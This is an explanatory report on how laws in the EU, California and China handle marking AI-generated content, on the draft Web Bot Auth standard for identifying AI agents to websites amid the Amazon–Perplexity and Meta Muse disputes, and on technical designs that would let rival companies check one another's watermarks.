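- a standard, publicly available method for sending a query to several companies' detectors and interpreting the answers;
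- a publicly readable signpost in the content, or a similar mechanism, that shows which detector to use;
- a joint detector run by a group of signatories, which any other signatory can join;
- another solution that works comparably well between signatories.

Signatories must adopt new interoperability standards "in a timely manner as they emerge", where technically feasible and relevant to how people use their systems. They must also cooperate in good faith on developing those standards, as far as their resources allow, but they have no deadline for finishing one.

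These requirements mean that each company must make its own detector easier for others to find and query, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't have to look for each other's watermarks. A joint detector would come closest to reading rivals' marks, but companies can choose another solution. A court could read "interoperable" in the Act more broadly, though the reference to technical feasibility would give companies a strong defence.

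The February deadline has no exception for text watermarks, but companies may still restrict who uses their text detectors. A newspaper that both Anthropic and OpenAI had approved might be able to check an article with one query, but a teacher whom neither company had approved would get no answer.

Google's four-company detector might qualify as a joint detector if Google let every signatory join, including small firms. Google and its partners have not published terms that would guarantee this.

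### Who signed and who enforces the rules

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July. By November 18, the European Commission listed 266, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with many small firms.

Several large developers, including Amazon, Apple, xAI, ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek, were not on the list. Also missing were Midjourney, ElevenLabs and Adobe, which is one of the main promoters of Content Credentials. These companies may comply with the Act in other ways, but the February deadline comes from the Code and doesn't directly bind them. ElevenLabs, whose marks only its own tool can read, could therefore keep that arrangement for longer, unless a regulator decided that the Act itself required more.

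Nvidia and Kakao were also missing from the Code's signatories, although Google's public detector reads their marks. Signing the Code and joining a shared detector are separate decisions.

The Commission planned to launch two task forces of signatories in September to share practices and improve the methods. On November 18, its page still described the launch as planned for September and reported no results. The task force for providers has little time left to help companies choose compatible solutions before February 2.

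It is too early to judge whether regulators will enforce the marking rules leniently, because the extension for older systems ended only on December 2. Authorities have had powers to act since August, and the new transparency duties were on the AI Board's agenda for September 17 (Brinsa, 2026, *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was facing criticism for the pace and resourcing of its enforcement of the AI Act as a whole. In November the Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes these as questions about safety incidents, not marking.

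### California and China put duties on platforms

California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. These companies must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool that detects content from their own systems. The law does not cover text. In October 2025, Assembly Bill 853 delayed the law's start from January to August 2, 2026, and added duties for large platforms from January 1, 2027.

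The platform duties apply to social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. These companies must look for provenance data in the content they distribute, tell users when the data reliably shows that AI made or substantially altered an item, and let users inspect the data. They may not knowingly strip provenance data or digital signatures if preserving them is technically feasible. A violation can cost $5,000 a day.

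This addresses the gap that the EU Code leaves at Instagram. A platform would no longer comply by reading only its own generator's metadata if a competitor used a qualifying format. But the duties cover only data that follows "widely adopted" specifications from an established standards body. A platform could argue that Content Credentials aren't widely adopted, since few news images carry them. The state could answer that many of the largest AI companies and platforms support C2PA. The duties also wouldn't force Google or OpenAI to give platforms access to a watermark detector that needs a secret key.

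China has required both marking and checking since September 1, 2025. Companies that generate content must add visible or audible labels in many cases. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated, along with the company and the item. The rules encourage watermarks but do not require them.

A Chinese platform must then check the metadata of what users post. When someone posts a picture from ByteDance's generator on Tencent's WeChat, for example, Tencent has to look for its competitor's label. If a platform finds a label in the metadata, it must tell viewers that the item is AI-generated. If it finds none but the user declares that AI made the item, it must say that the item may be AI-generated. If there is neither a metadata label nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other signs of AI, it must describe the item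 as suspected AI content. In all three cases the platform adds its own identifying information to the metadata.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking duty begins | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | September 1, 2025 |
| Covers text | Yes | No | Yes |
| Platforms must look for other companies' metadata | Not under Article 50(2) | From January 1, 2027 | Yes |
| AI companies must look for rivals' watermarks | No | No | No |

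China imposed a mandatory national standard for the labels instead of waiting for companies to agree on a format. The standard took effect on the same day as the labelling duties, so platforms knew what to look for. However, the system depends heavily on metadata, which a screenshot discards. The rules ban malicious removal, but somebody who wants to deceive viewers may ignore the ban, and the platform must then guess at the content's origin.

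Platforms with a duty to look for labels may still miss them or fail to show them clearly. Indicator's audits did not cover platforms in mainland China. Similar audits of WeChat and Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app, would show how much the duty achieves. Repeating the original audits after January would allow a before-and-after comparison for California, although other changes at the platforms could also affect the results.

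### Did the law produce shared checking?

The AI Act quickly led companies to mark more of their output. The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI, which declined to release a text watermark in 2024 but introduced one in October 2026, citing the Act. Anthropic had started marking its output in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*).

A common deadline also reduces the risk of going first. If only Anthropic had to mark its text, customers who disliked the watermark could move to ChatGPT, but they gain less by moving if OpenAI has to mark its text too. Some risk remains because users can still switch to open-weight models. For open-source systems, the Code calls only for documentation with instructions not to remove or tamper with metadata.

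The law has done less for shared checking. Uuk notes that developers who signed the Code will each implement their own text watermark. Google's shared detector for other media opened four months before the Code's interoperability deadline, and half of the companies whose marks it reads had not signed the Code. Commercial licensing therefore explains the detector better than a legal duty to share does. The Act may still have helped indirectly, since a company that needed a watermark by a fixed date had more reason to license one that already worked.

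A marking duty is also easier to enforce than a duty to support shared checks. A regulator can generate a picture with a company's tool and run it through that company's detector. If the mark is missing, only that company is responsible. When a shared check fails, the fault could be with the company that marked the picture, the service that passed on the query or the company that ran the detector, and each has a reason to blame the others.

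### Whether to wait for standards

Email's history is a good argument for waiting for a standard before imposing rules, because DMARC already existed when Google and Yahoo imposed theirs on bulk senders. Ten AI companies that wanted to check one another's watermarks might need 45 separate arrangements, one for each pair, but a standard for watermark queries would let each company build only one connection.

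A rushed standard could also do lasting damage. It might give people who want to remove or forge watermarks access to detectors, or combine many unreliable text detectors, whose false alarms would add up. Mistakes are hard to correct once companies depend on a format, as C2PA's trouble with revoked certificates shows.

But during the wait, companies continue to mark files in incompatible ways, and a later standard will not change the marks already in those files. The companies most likely to write the standard can also delay their own duty to adopt it by taking longer to finish it.

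Nearly five years after the main call-signing deadline under US phone law, the FCC was still considering whether to require a method for older, non-IP equipment.

The Code avoids part of this problem by setting a date for a first interoperability solution without waiting for a finished standard. That seems better than an open-ended delay, because companies can meet the deadline while keeping their own watermarks and secret keys. The greater danger is that they will choose incompatible solutions. If one company added a signpost, another accepted standard queries and a third joined a shared detector, each could claim to comply, but someone with a suspicious picture would still have to try all three. After February 2, regulators could test for this by giving an ordinary user unlabelled files from several signatories and counting how many the user can identify without knowing which company to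 ask.

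## AI agent identity: why an operator may not want its agent recognised

An AI company seldom loses much by watermarking a picture, but an AI agent that identifies itself to an online shop may lose access to it. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal AI assistant, from its store, citing security, privacy and transparency concerns. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had already asked Meta to remove the store from Muse entirely.

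Engineers at Google and at Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, are writing Web Bot Auth, the main proposed standard for identifying agents to websites. It makes an agent's signature easy to check, but each operator decides whether to sign.

### One signed request

Suppose a company runs a shopping agent at shopbot.example, and a user asks it to find a kettle at store.example. The company first creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a key directory, a small file at a fixed address on its own website. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe what happens next:

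1. The agent writes its request for the kettle page and adds three headers, which are lines of information that travel with a web request. One names shopbot.example as the place to find the key. Another lists what the signature covers, when it expires and which key made it. The last contains the signature.
2. The store fetches the key directory over a secure connection, unless it already has a recent copy.
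3. The store picks out the key that the request names and checks the signature.
4. The store applies its own policy to that directory's address. It might let the agent in, limit how many pages it can load or block it.

The store needs no contract with the operator and no secret key, so this is public verification, as with email signatures. It improves on the usual methods. Most bots give a name in the User-Agent header, but anyone can enter any name there. Many operators also publish the network addresses their bots use, but an operator that rents cloud computers shares those addresses with the cloud company's other customers.

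The store recognises the agent by its directory's address rather than its key, so the operator can replace its keys and still be recognised. But the store must remember which directory each key came from. Otherwise a scraper could publish its own key at scraper.example, visit the store once, and then sign a request that names shopbot.example. A store that remembered only the key would accept the signature and blame ShopBot for whatever the scraper did. ShopBot could not detect this, because the store would never contact its directory. Meunier and Major therefore require stores to look up the address and the key together.

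A related risk is that anyone can copy someone else's public key and host it at their own address, as the engineer Jonathan Hoyland pointed out at a November 2025 meeting (IETF minutes, 2025). The current draft recommends signing a directory's response with each key it lists, which proves that somebody holding the private keys approved the list. Signing is optional when a store fetches the directory itself.

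### What a valid signature proves

The signature proves that someone with a key published at shopbot.example signed the covered parts of the request. It does not prove who operates the agent. The store can connect the address to a company if it knows who owns the domain, but a fraudster could register shopbot-deals.example and sign every request correctly. A DMARC pass on an email has the same limitation.

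The store also learns nothing about the user or what the user authorised. If the agent orders ten kettles, the store cannot tell from the signature whether the user wanted only one. Meunier and Major leave authorisation and delegation out of the protocol, and write that a valid signature does not show whether an agent is benign.

The signature may protect only part of the request itself. It must cover at least the store's name and the directory's address. If it covers only these, anyone who obtains a copy can attach it to a different request to the same store until it expires, and the recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours. For example, a thief could use a signature made for viewing a kettle to place an order, but would still need access to a customer's account. An operator can prevent this by also signing the page address and the type of request. The signature covers the body of a request,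 which contains the details of an order, only if the agent adds a hash of it.

If someone steals the private key, the operator can only remove the matching public key from the directory. A store that keeps its copy of the directory for a day may go on accepting the stolen key for that long, because the protocol gives the operator no way to warn stores sooner.

Several companies may handle one request. An agent might use a browser that another company runs in the cloud, and both the agent and the browser company can sign the request. The browser company's signature can cover the agent's, which shows that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent's operator authorised the browser to act for it.

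### A standard behind schedule

The IETF approved the working group's charter on October 23, 2025, according to the history on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page. Mark Nottingham, the engineer who requested the group, wanted to leave out most uses involving AI agents, which he called "more uncertain and complex" than the urgent needs of other bots (Nottingham, 2025, *Web Bot Auth*). The charter still includes agents that read or use websites on a person's behalf, along with search engines, web archives and crawlers that collect AI training data.

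The IETF's *Web Bot Auth* charter excludes several things a shop might want:

- confirming who the user is;
- standard terms for what a bot intends to do;
- tracking or assigning reputations;
- telling bots that do not take part from human visitors.

It also excludes traffic between agents and services built for software, so it covers only part of what agents do online.

The group was due to send two specifications for final approval by April 2026 and operating guidance by August. In early September, its page still listed no document for any of the three milestones. The group had adopted its first draft only on September 1, according to the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). That draft expires in March 2027 unless somebody updates it, and its contents can still change.

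Sources describe the protocol's status differently, partly because the working group adopted it late. The explainer *web-bot-auth* calls it an IETF protocol, which makes it sound finished. TinyFish's *Web Bot Auth Signs the Sender* describes it as an individual draft that the group had not adopted, which was true until September. It is now a working group draft, but still not a standard.

Rivalry between companies does not obviously explain the delay. At the November 2025 meeting, several engineers objected to the documents and asked the group to define the problem first. One of them, Brian Campbell, suggested mutual TLS, in which both sides prove their identities when they open a connection, as an approach that would take less work. These are ordinary engineering disagreements in a group whose members want different things from it.

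Companies have started using the protocol anyway. According to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, OpenAI signs requests from its browsing agent, Operator, and Google is experimenting with signatures for its own agent. Cloudflare, the web host Vercel and Amazon's cloud firewall check these signatures. Amazon therefore sells other websites a tool for recognising agents, while it has been trying to keep agents out of its own store.

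### Amazon against Perplexity

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon while the user is logged in. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person and for refusing to stop when asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

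According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing AI product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling. FindLaw reports that Amazon denied lost advertising was its main concern and said the assistant would lead to a "degraded shopping experience". The two explanations overlap, because Amazon's idea of a good shopping experience includes recommendations it controls, and an assistant that goes straight to the requested product makes those recommendations less valuable.

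On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected. She found that the agents needed Amazon's permission as well as the user's to enter an account. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals paused the order about a week later and overturned it on August 4.

The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. According to the court's account, as described in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), Comet runs on the user's own computer. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the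 one who accesses Amazon. A similar claim under California law failed for the same reason.

Perplexity compared its assistant to Safari filling in an address at checkout. Amazon answered that an agent does far more than a browser, and that Perplexity itself had described the assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The judges did not settle which comparison was better. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that they also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak and its security concerns unconvincing. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology." MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on September 10 the court rejected another Amazon attempt to stop Perplexity.

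The ruling concerned only a temporary order, not the final outcome, and it left Amazon free to sue for breach of its terms of service. Cooley adds that the result could differ for a more independent agent, or for one whose company contacts the website from its own servers.

Amazon returned to the lower court on September 21. In its amended complaint, Amazon relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with how Perplexity's own servers behaved (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The behaviour of those servers was central to the August ruling, so new evidence about it could matter a great deal.

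The ruling may also make signatures less common. Cooley warns developers that they face more legal risk if their agents don't connect to sites through the user's computer. But signing is easiest when the agent runs on the operator's servers, because the private key never leaves those servers. If every copy of a browser contained the key, a user could extract it and sign anything in the operator's name. The operator could instead sign each request centrally and send the signature to the user's computer, but that takes extra work and gives the operator no legal protection.

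### When signing pays

An honest operator has good reasons to sign its agent's requests. Sites that welcome agents can let the agent through without CAPTCHAs, and impostors find it harder to damage the operator's reputation. But signing also lets a site block, limit or charge the agent with one rule. A shop with its own assistant could also let outside agents in but give them slower service or worse offers.

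Suppose an unsigned agent gets through on 70% of its visits to any site, while a signed one gets through on 95% of visits to welcoming sites and none to hostile sites. If a share h of the agent's visits go to hostile sites, signing everywhere is better only when 0.95(1 − h) > 0.70, so h must be below about 26%. A general research agent might easily meet that condition, but a shopping agent whose users mostly want Amazon would not.

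An operator can do better by signing only where it helps. Meunier and Major let each client choose whether to sign a request. If 20% of visits are to hostile sites, an agent that signs everywhere succeeds on 76% of visits, while one that signs only at welcoming sites succeeds on 90%. Signatures could therefore become common across the web and still be missing at the sites whose owners most want to know who is visiting.

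A hostile site can respond by refusing every visitor it suspects of being an unsigned bot. The draft lets a site reject a request and ask for a signature. But Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature doesn't show whether the visitor is a bot, a human or somebody avoiding detection. A site that rejected all unsigned requests today would lose nearly all its human customers, since ordinary browsers don't sign their requests either.

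Staying unsigned does not guarantee access. Amazon told GeekWire that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, yet Amazon recognised it well enough to show its users a pop-up about an "unauthorized AI agent". If sites get better at spotting agents by their behaviour, the 70% in the example will fall, and signing will become more attractive provided that sites admit at least some of the agents that sign.

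### Security or rivalry?

Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said that outside applications should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate," and compared Muse to a food delivery app, which has to respect a restaurant's wish not to be listed. This principle is reasonable between businesses, but less obviously right for an agent working inside a customer's own account, since the customer could lawfully take the same actions.

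Amazon also said that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. When it launched Muse, Meta said that the agent has "no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" and uses them through secure storage. If Amazon is right, it has a good security reason to block Muse, and a signature would not fix the problem. But Amazon also complained to Business Insider that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. That is mainly a commercial complaint, though customers may lose something too.

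The best evidence would be how Amazon treats agents that identify themselves. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. OpenAI already signs Operator's requests, so signing would apparently not be enough for Amazon to allow an agent. A fairer test would be an agent that signs its requests, never handles passwords and belongs to a company with no shopping or advertising business. If Amazon also blocked that agent, security would be a poor explanation.

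Rivalry looks like a stronger cause here than in the other cases. Amazon has its own shopping assistants, and Bishop describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship when agents do the buying. If a shop admits a competitor's agent, its customers may stop visiting the shop's own pages, whereas a phone carrier doesn't lose a subscriber to a competitor by checking that competitor's signature.

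Google's rules for bulk email show that a gatekeeper can make signing worthwhile by refusing those who don't sign. Amazon probably has enough customers to do the same with agents, but it asked Meta to leave, whereas Google wanted authenticated mail to arrive.

### Who decides which agents are welcome

A small shop that receives a valid signature from an unfamiliar address still has to decide whether to trust the agent that sent it. Few shops will investigate hundreds of agents themselves, so somebody will offer them a list of agents to trust. The working group's charter does not allow it to assign reputations, which leaves the most commercially sensitive decision to companies outside the standard.

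Before the group existed, Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare expected such lists, calling them "catalogs" that connect public keys to information about their owners (*Web bot auth Glossary*, 2025). Meunier wanted them to resist tampering as public certificate logs do. That would help people catch a false entry, but not help an operator whose application the list's keeper had rejected or ignored.

*Registry and Signature Agent card* (June 2026), a proposal that the IETF hosts but has not endorsed, describes a registry and a standard "card" of information about each agent. According to Meunier and Major, such a registry lists the addresses of key directories and leaves the keys with the operators. A shop would still fetch each key itself, so the registry's keeper could not secretly substitute a different key at the same address. But the keeper could omit a competitor. If it charged operators for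 a listing, it might also become too willing to list them, like the phone carriers that vouch for their paying customers.

Cloudflare is an obvious candidate to keep such a list. By its own estimate, it runs reverse proxies, computers that receive visitors' requests before the website does, for about a fifth of all websites, so its defaults matter more than most companies' policies. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default on sites new to its service, unless the owner allowed them. In August 2025 it introduced a separate category, "signed agents", for agents that act for a user, which lets site owners set different rules for them. That month it also removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots after accusing it of disguising its crawlers to get around blocks. Perplexity disputed the accusation.

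Critics object that Cloudflare is helping to write the rules for recognising bots while selling the service that enforces them. An operator that Cloudflare rejects could lose access to millions of sites whose owners never considered its case. According to Meunier's own glossary, a reverse proxy could vet agents or issue their credentials, which is the role the critics fear.

Web Bot Auth is an open protocol. An engineer at Google co-wrote it, any site can check a signature without using Cloudflare, and an operator needs nobody's approval to publish a key. This makes it much less restrictive than a watermark with a secret key, but it answers only part of the objection to Cloudflare. A site owner who can check signatures independently may still accept whatever policy comes with the hosting service, because changing it takes time and most agents bring in little money.

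The IETF's *DRAFT Charter* said the design should not introduce new "choke points" around the identity of software that visits websites. The approved charter is milder and asks the group to take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and to address the effects on the openness of the web. The operating guidance due in August 2026 was one place to do that.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes hiding the agent's identity. A site could separate wanted from unwanted traffic and limit how much each bot sends, without tying a request to a particular sender. A shop could then admit well-behaved agents but would find it harder to single out Meta's. Somebody must still decide which bots qualify, and could exclude a competitor's at that stage. The shop would also find it harder to complain to the right operator when something went wrong.

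### Permission to spend money

A shop that has recognised an agent still needs to know whether the customer agreed to the purchase. Several companies announced payment schemes for this in 2025, and they vouch for different facts:

| Scheme | What the shop or bank receives |
|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | A signed request from an agent that Visa has approved |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | A token that replaces the card number and is tied to a registered agent |
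| Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | "Mandates", signed records of what the user asked for and approved |
| OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol | A payment token limited to one seller and a maximum amount |

The schemes can partly work together. Visa developed its protocol with Cloudflare and used the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth, so a shop can use much of the same software to check both. Mastercard and other companies backed AP2 at its launch, and an AP2 mandate can in principle accompany a payment by card or by other means. But a firm that can read a competitor's proof does not have to honour it. A token for a Mastercard account does not let a shop collect money through Visa's network, and Visa's approval of an agent does not oblige Mastercard to approve it.

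Payment networks have more reason to recognise agents than Amazon does, because they earn money when a purchase goes through and don't sell the goods themselves. But they compete with each other to register the agents. An operator may have to meet each network's requirements separately, even if it signs its requests the same way for all of them.

Even with signatures, who pays for fraud depends on consumer law and on the contracts between shops, banks and card networks. When a thief uses a stolen card online, the shop often bears the loss, but the customer's bank usually bears it if the bank confirmed the customer's identity during the purchase. Agents add cases that fit these rules badly. Suppose a user approves a kettle for up to $50 and the agent buys one for $90. Nobody stole the card, and the shop may have done nothing wrong. A signed mandate would strengthen the user's claim by proving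 that the agent exceeded its limit, but somebody would still have to decide whether the agent's operator, the bank or the shop refunds the $40.

In February 2026 the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper for public comment on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The centre asked how an organisation should identify its agents, limit what they may do and keep a record that connects each action to a responsible person. It is looking to existing standards such as OAuth, which lets people give one online service limited access to their account at another.

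NIST's project deals mainly with agents inside organisations, where rivalry is a smaller obstacle because the same employer can often control both the agent and the system it uses. A bank that wants its own agent to read its customer files has good reason to give that agent an identity and to accept it. The guidance could still help with shopping agents if it included a common way to express limits such as "one kettle, up to $50". But it could not oblige a shop to accept an agent with that permission, because it is voluntary for private companies.

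## Ways for rival AI companies to check each other's watermarks

Suppose a newsroom receives a leaked memo and a photograph, and wants to know whether any of five competing AI companies generated them. Each company marks its output with its own secret key. The newsroom could ask each company in turn, but at least five designs would make that unnecessary. They differ most in who sees the leaked material and in what happens when a company won't take part.

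| Design | Who sees the item | If one company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A broker queries every detector | The broker and all five companies | Four answers and a gap |
| A neutral body holds every key | The neutral body | A gap, but keys it already holds still work |
| Anyone can check a public signature | Only the newsroom | A gap, but published keys still work |
| A cryptographic protocol hides the text | Only the newsroom | Four answers and a gap |
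| Companies keep searchable fingerprints | Depends on who computes the fingerprint | The company's output is missing from the search |

### A broker that asks every company

The newsroom uploads the memo once. The broker sends a copy to each company's detector, translates the results into common terms and returns a single report. No company has to change its watermark or hand over a key, so this is probably the cheapest design to build. The EU's Code also accepts a standard method for such queries as one of its interoperability solutions.

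A broker has to translate detectors' results carefully because they come in different forms. *VendorBench-100* (2026), a benchmark of tools that detect fake images, found that some commercial services return tags, others return scores and others return a verdict in free text. Watermark detectors differ too. Google's published text detector can return "uncertain", as Nemecek and colleagues point out, while OpenAI's reports only whether it found a watermark. A broker that converted "uncertain" into "no watermark" would mislead the newsroom. Any broker would also have to deal with false alarms, which add up as it queries more detectors.

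If one company refuses to check text for its watermark, a negative result from the others is weaker evidence that a person wrote the text. Suppose people wrote 50 of 100 memos and each of five companies' models wrote 10. Each company's detector finds 80% of its own watermarks, the rate OpenAI reported for 200-token passages, and there are no false alarms. If all five companies check the memos, they find no watermark in 60, of which AI wrote 10 (17%). If one company refuses, the other four find no watermark in 68, of which AI wrote 18 (26%).

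A broker that queries companies' detectors would have larger gaps in coverage for images today. Indicator looked at 13 companies that generate or host AI media, and seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector that the broker could query.

The newsroom has to trust the broker to pass on the answers accurately, and each company to tell the truth about its own output. Fairoze and colleagues see a conflict of interest, because a company accused of generating harmful text would itself report whether the text carries its watermark. The memo also goes to all five companies, and it might be about one of them.

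The broker could hide the newsroom's name, but a company that can't tell the broker's customers apart would have to rely on the broker to limit each customer's queries. Milis and colleagues suggest that such limits can slow down an attacker who keeps editing a text until the detector stops recognising it.

### A neutral body with every key

Each company could instead deposit its key and detector with an independent organisation, which would run all five checks. The newsroom would show the memo only to that organisation, and no AI company would learn about it. The checks would work as well on edited text as the companies' own, because they would use the same detectors.

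Unlike a broker, a neutral body would see the detectors' internal scores, so it could set stricter thresholds to keep the combined false-alarm rate low without showing those scores to potential forgers. If a company left, the body could keep its key unless the contract required deletion. The newsroom could then still check the company's older output, though the company could switch to a new key for everything it generated afterwards.

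Handing the keys to an organisation would also help settle a dispute about privacy. Anthropic says its text watermark does not identify users. Nemecek and colleagues explain that outsiders cannot confirm this, because a company that gave each customer a different key could trace a text by finding which key matched. An organisation holding the keys would know how many there were. Nemecek and colleagues call for a smaller step, which is for accredited auditors to examine how companies manage their keys.

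Anyone who holds the key to one of these watermarks can usually forge it. An intruder who stole the neutral body's keys could mark a fake memo as the work of any of the five companies, much as the DigiNotar intruder could impersonate any website. The body would also need funding, and it would have to secure and update five detectors, including image detectors that their owners regard as trade secrets.

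*Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) imagines a similar system, a global detector for every language model registered on the European market, but describes interoperability as largely unexplored in research. Google's four-company detector for images, video and audio is the nearest working example, but a competitor runs it. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the Code's signatories had no shared way to query one another's text detectors.

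### A signature that anyone can check

With a publicly detectable watermark, the newsroom would download five public keys and check the memo on its own computer, without showing it to anyone else. It would only have to trust that each key belonged to the right company. Once a company had published its key, it could not stop anyone from checking its older texts.

The text scheme by Fairoze and colleagues works as follows:

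1. The model writes a short opening passage in the normal way.
2. The software hashes the passage, signs the hash with the company's private key and scrambles the signature so that it looks random.
3. The model writes the next few characters, and the software hashes them. If the result matches the next bits of the signature, it keeps them. Otherwise the model tries again.
4. This continues until the text contains the whole signature.

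If each piece of text carries two bits of the signature, the model needs four attempts per piece, on average, to produce text whose hash matches those bits. To check a memo, a newsroom's software hashes the same pieces, recovers the signature and tests it with the public key. The check took about a hundredth of a second when the software knew where the signature began.

Length is the main obstacle. Even the most compact version needed around 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, for one signature, so a one-page memo might be too short. Editing is nearly as serious a problem, because each hash also covers the earlier pieces and changing one word can spoil everything after it. The scheme guarantees detection only if an unbroken stretch about twice as long as the signed block survives.

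The evidence on writing quality conflicts. Fairoze and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to grade the output and found no clear difference from ordinary text. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the scheme on a smaller model and found the signature in 97.4% of 1,000-token texts, but the watermarked model solved none of the problems in a coding test, compared with 55% without the watermark. Both results may be right, because a short program has fewer acceptable continuations than a long news story and may end before the whole signature is embedded. The scheme looks usable for long prose at best.

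Fu and colleagues try to make a public mark survive editing by hiding only a short identifier, which the company signs and lists in a public registry. Their software turns the identifier into 96 yes-or-no equations and steers word choices so that each word indicates the right answer to one of them. The newsroom's software would tally these answers and look for a registered identifier that matches most of them, so a few wrong answers do little harm.

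In a test of the prototype, the detector recognised 29 of 30 texts after random substitutions had replaced a tenth of the tokens, and it rejected all 30 unmarked texts. But each text had 2,000 tokens, and 30 correct rejections are compatible with a false-positive rate of nearly 10%. More importantly, the prototype used a placeholder for the hardest part of the design, the component that should let outsiders read the votes without being able to forge them.

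Other researchers are working on pseudorandom codes, which Christ and Gunn introduced in 2024. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy so a message can survive some damage, but the redundancy leaves a pattern. A pseudorandom code looks random to anyone without the key, so it can guide a model's word choices without visibly changing the writing. Fairoze and colleagues mention a later public scheme by Golowich and Moitra that tolerates insertions and deletions, but suggest it still needs to become more efficient in practice. In October 2026, Milis and colleagues wrote that no cryptographic design was yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at the same time.

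Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, prove in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* that such a watermark could exist for images. The software would compute a fingerprint of the picture's visible features, sign it, and hide both in the picture. A checker would verify the signature and compare the hidden fingerprint with one newly computed from the picture.

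The proof assumes that nobody can make a different picture with a matching fingerprint, but current fingerprints don't meet that condition. The researchers scored several fingerprints on how well they distinguished altered copies of a picture from different pictures, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. One of the best scored 0.986 on ordinary edits, but only 0.057 when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255, which means it was nearly always wrong.

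### Publishing half of a watermark

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise for text watermarks. A company uses two keys and picks one at random for each word. It publishes one key, so that a newsroom or a rival can build the check into its own software, and keeps the other secret. Anyone who uses the published key to forge or remove the watermark will change the public half of the signal more than the private half, and the company can look for that imbalance.

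The public detector is weaker than the full detector because it uses only half the signal. In tests on watermarked passages averaging 360 tokens, with the false-positive rate set at 0.1%, the public detector missed 62% of passages after software had replaced about a fifth of the words, while the full detector missed 27%. After another model had completely rewritten the passages, the public detector missed 92% and the full detector missed 82%.

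Forgery is the greater risk for a newsroom. A careful attacker with full access to the public detector could make forgeries that passed the company's two private tests up to 45% of the time. The public detector accepted nearly all of them. So a newsroom that found a public mark in an explosive memo would still want the company to run its private tests, and the company could refuse or ask to see the memo. Forgery would be much harder if the company hosted the public detector and gave only yes-or-no answers, but then the newsroom would again have to upload the memo to the company.

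Most of the researchers work at Meta, which runs social platforms that would benefit if other AI companies made their text detectors public. That is no reason to doubt the measurements. If Meta published one of TextSeal's two keys, it would be easier to persuade its competitors to do the same.

### Checking a text without showing it

VOW, a protocol by Luan and colleagues, lets a company apply its secret key to a text it cannot read. The watermark sorts each token (a word or part of a word), together with the two before it, into a "green" or "red" group, and the model favours green tokens. A newsroom checking a text needs the company's key to learn the colours but does not want the company to read it.

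The newsroom's software converts each word and its context into H, an element of a mathematical group. It picks a random secret number r and sends H^r to the company. The company raises H^r to the power of its key k and returns H^(rk), along with a proof that it used the key it had publicly committed to. The newsroom removes r to get H^k, which determines the word's colour. The company sees only H^r, which looks random, and the newsroom never learns k.

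The newsroom then counts the green words. If half of all possible words are green, an unmarked passage with 200 different word-and-context combinations should have about 100 green words. Fewer than one in 100,000 such passages would have 131 or more.

At that false-positive rate, the detector found 99.4% of marked 200-token texts and 93.6% of marked 100-token texts, and it wrongly flagged six of a million unmarked texts. A company can refuse to answer, but it cannot return a false answer that passes the newsroom's checks. The newsroom can also keep the exchange as evidence that a court could later verify without the company's help. The company still learns roughly how long the memo is, when the newsroom checked it and which account made the request.

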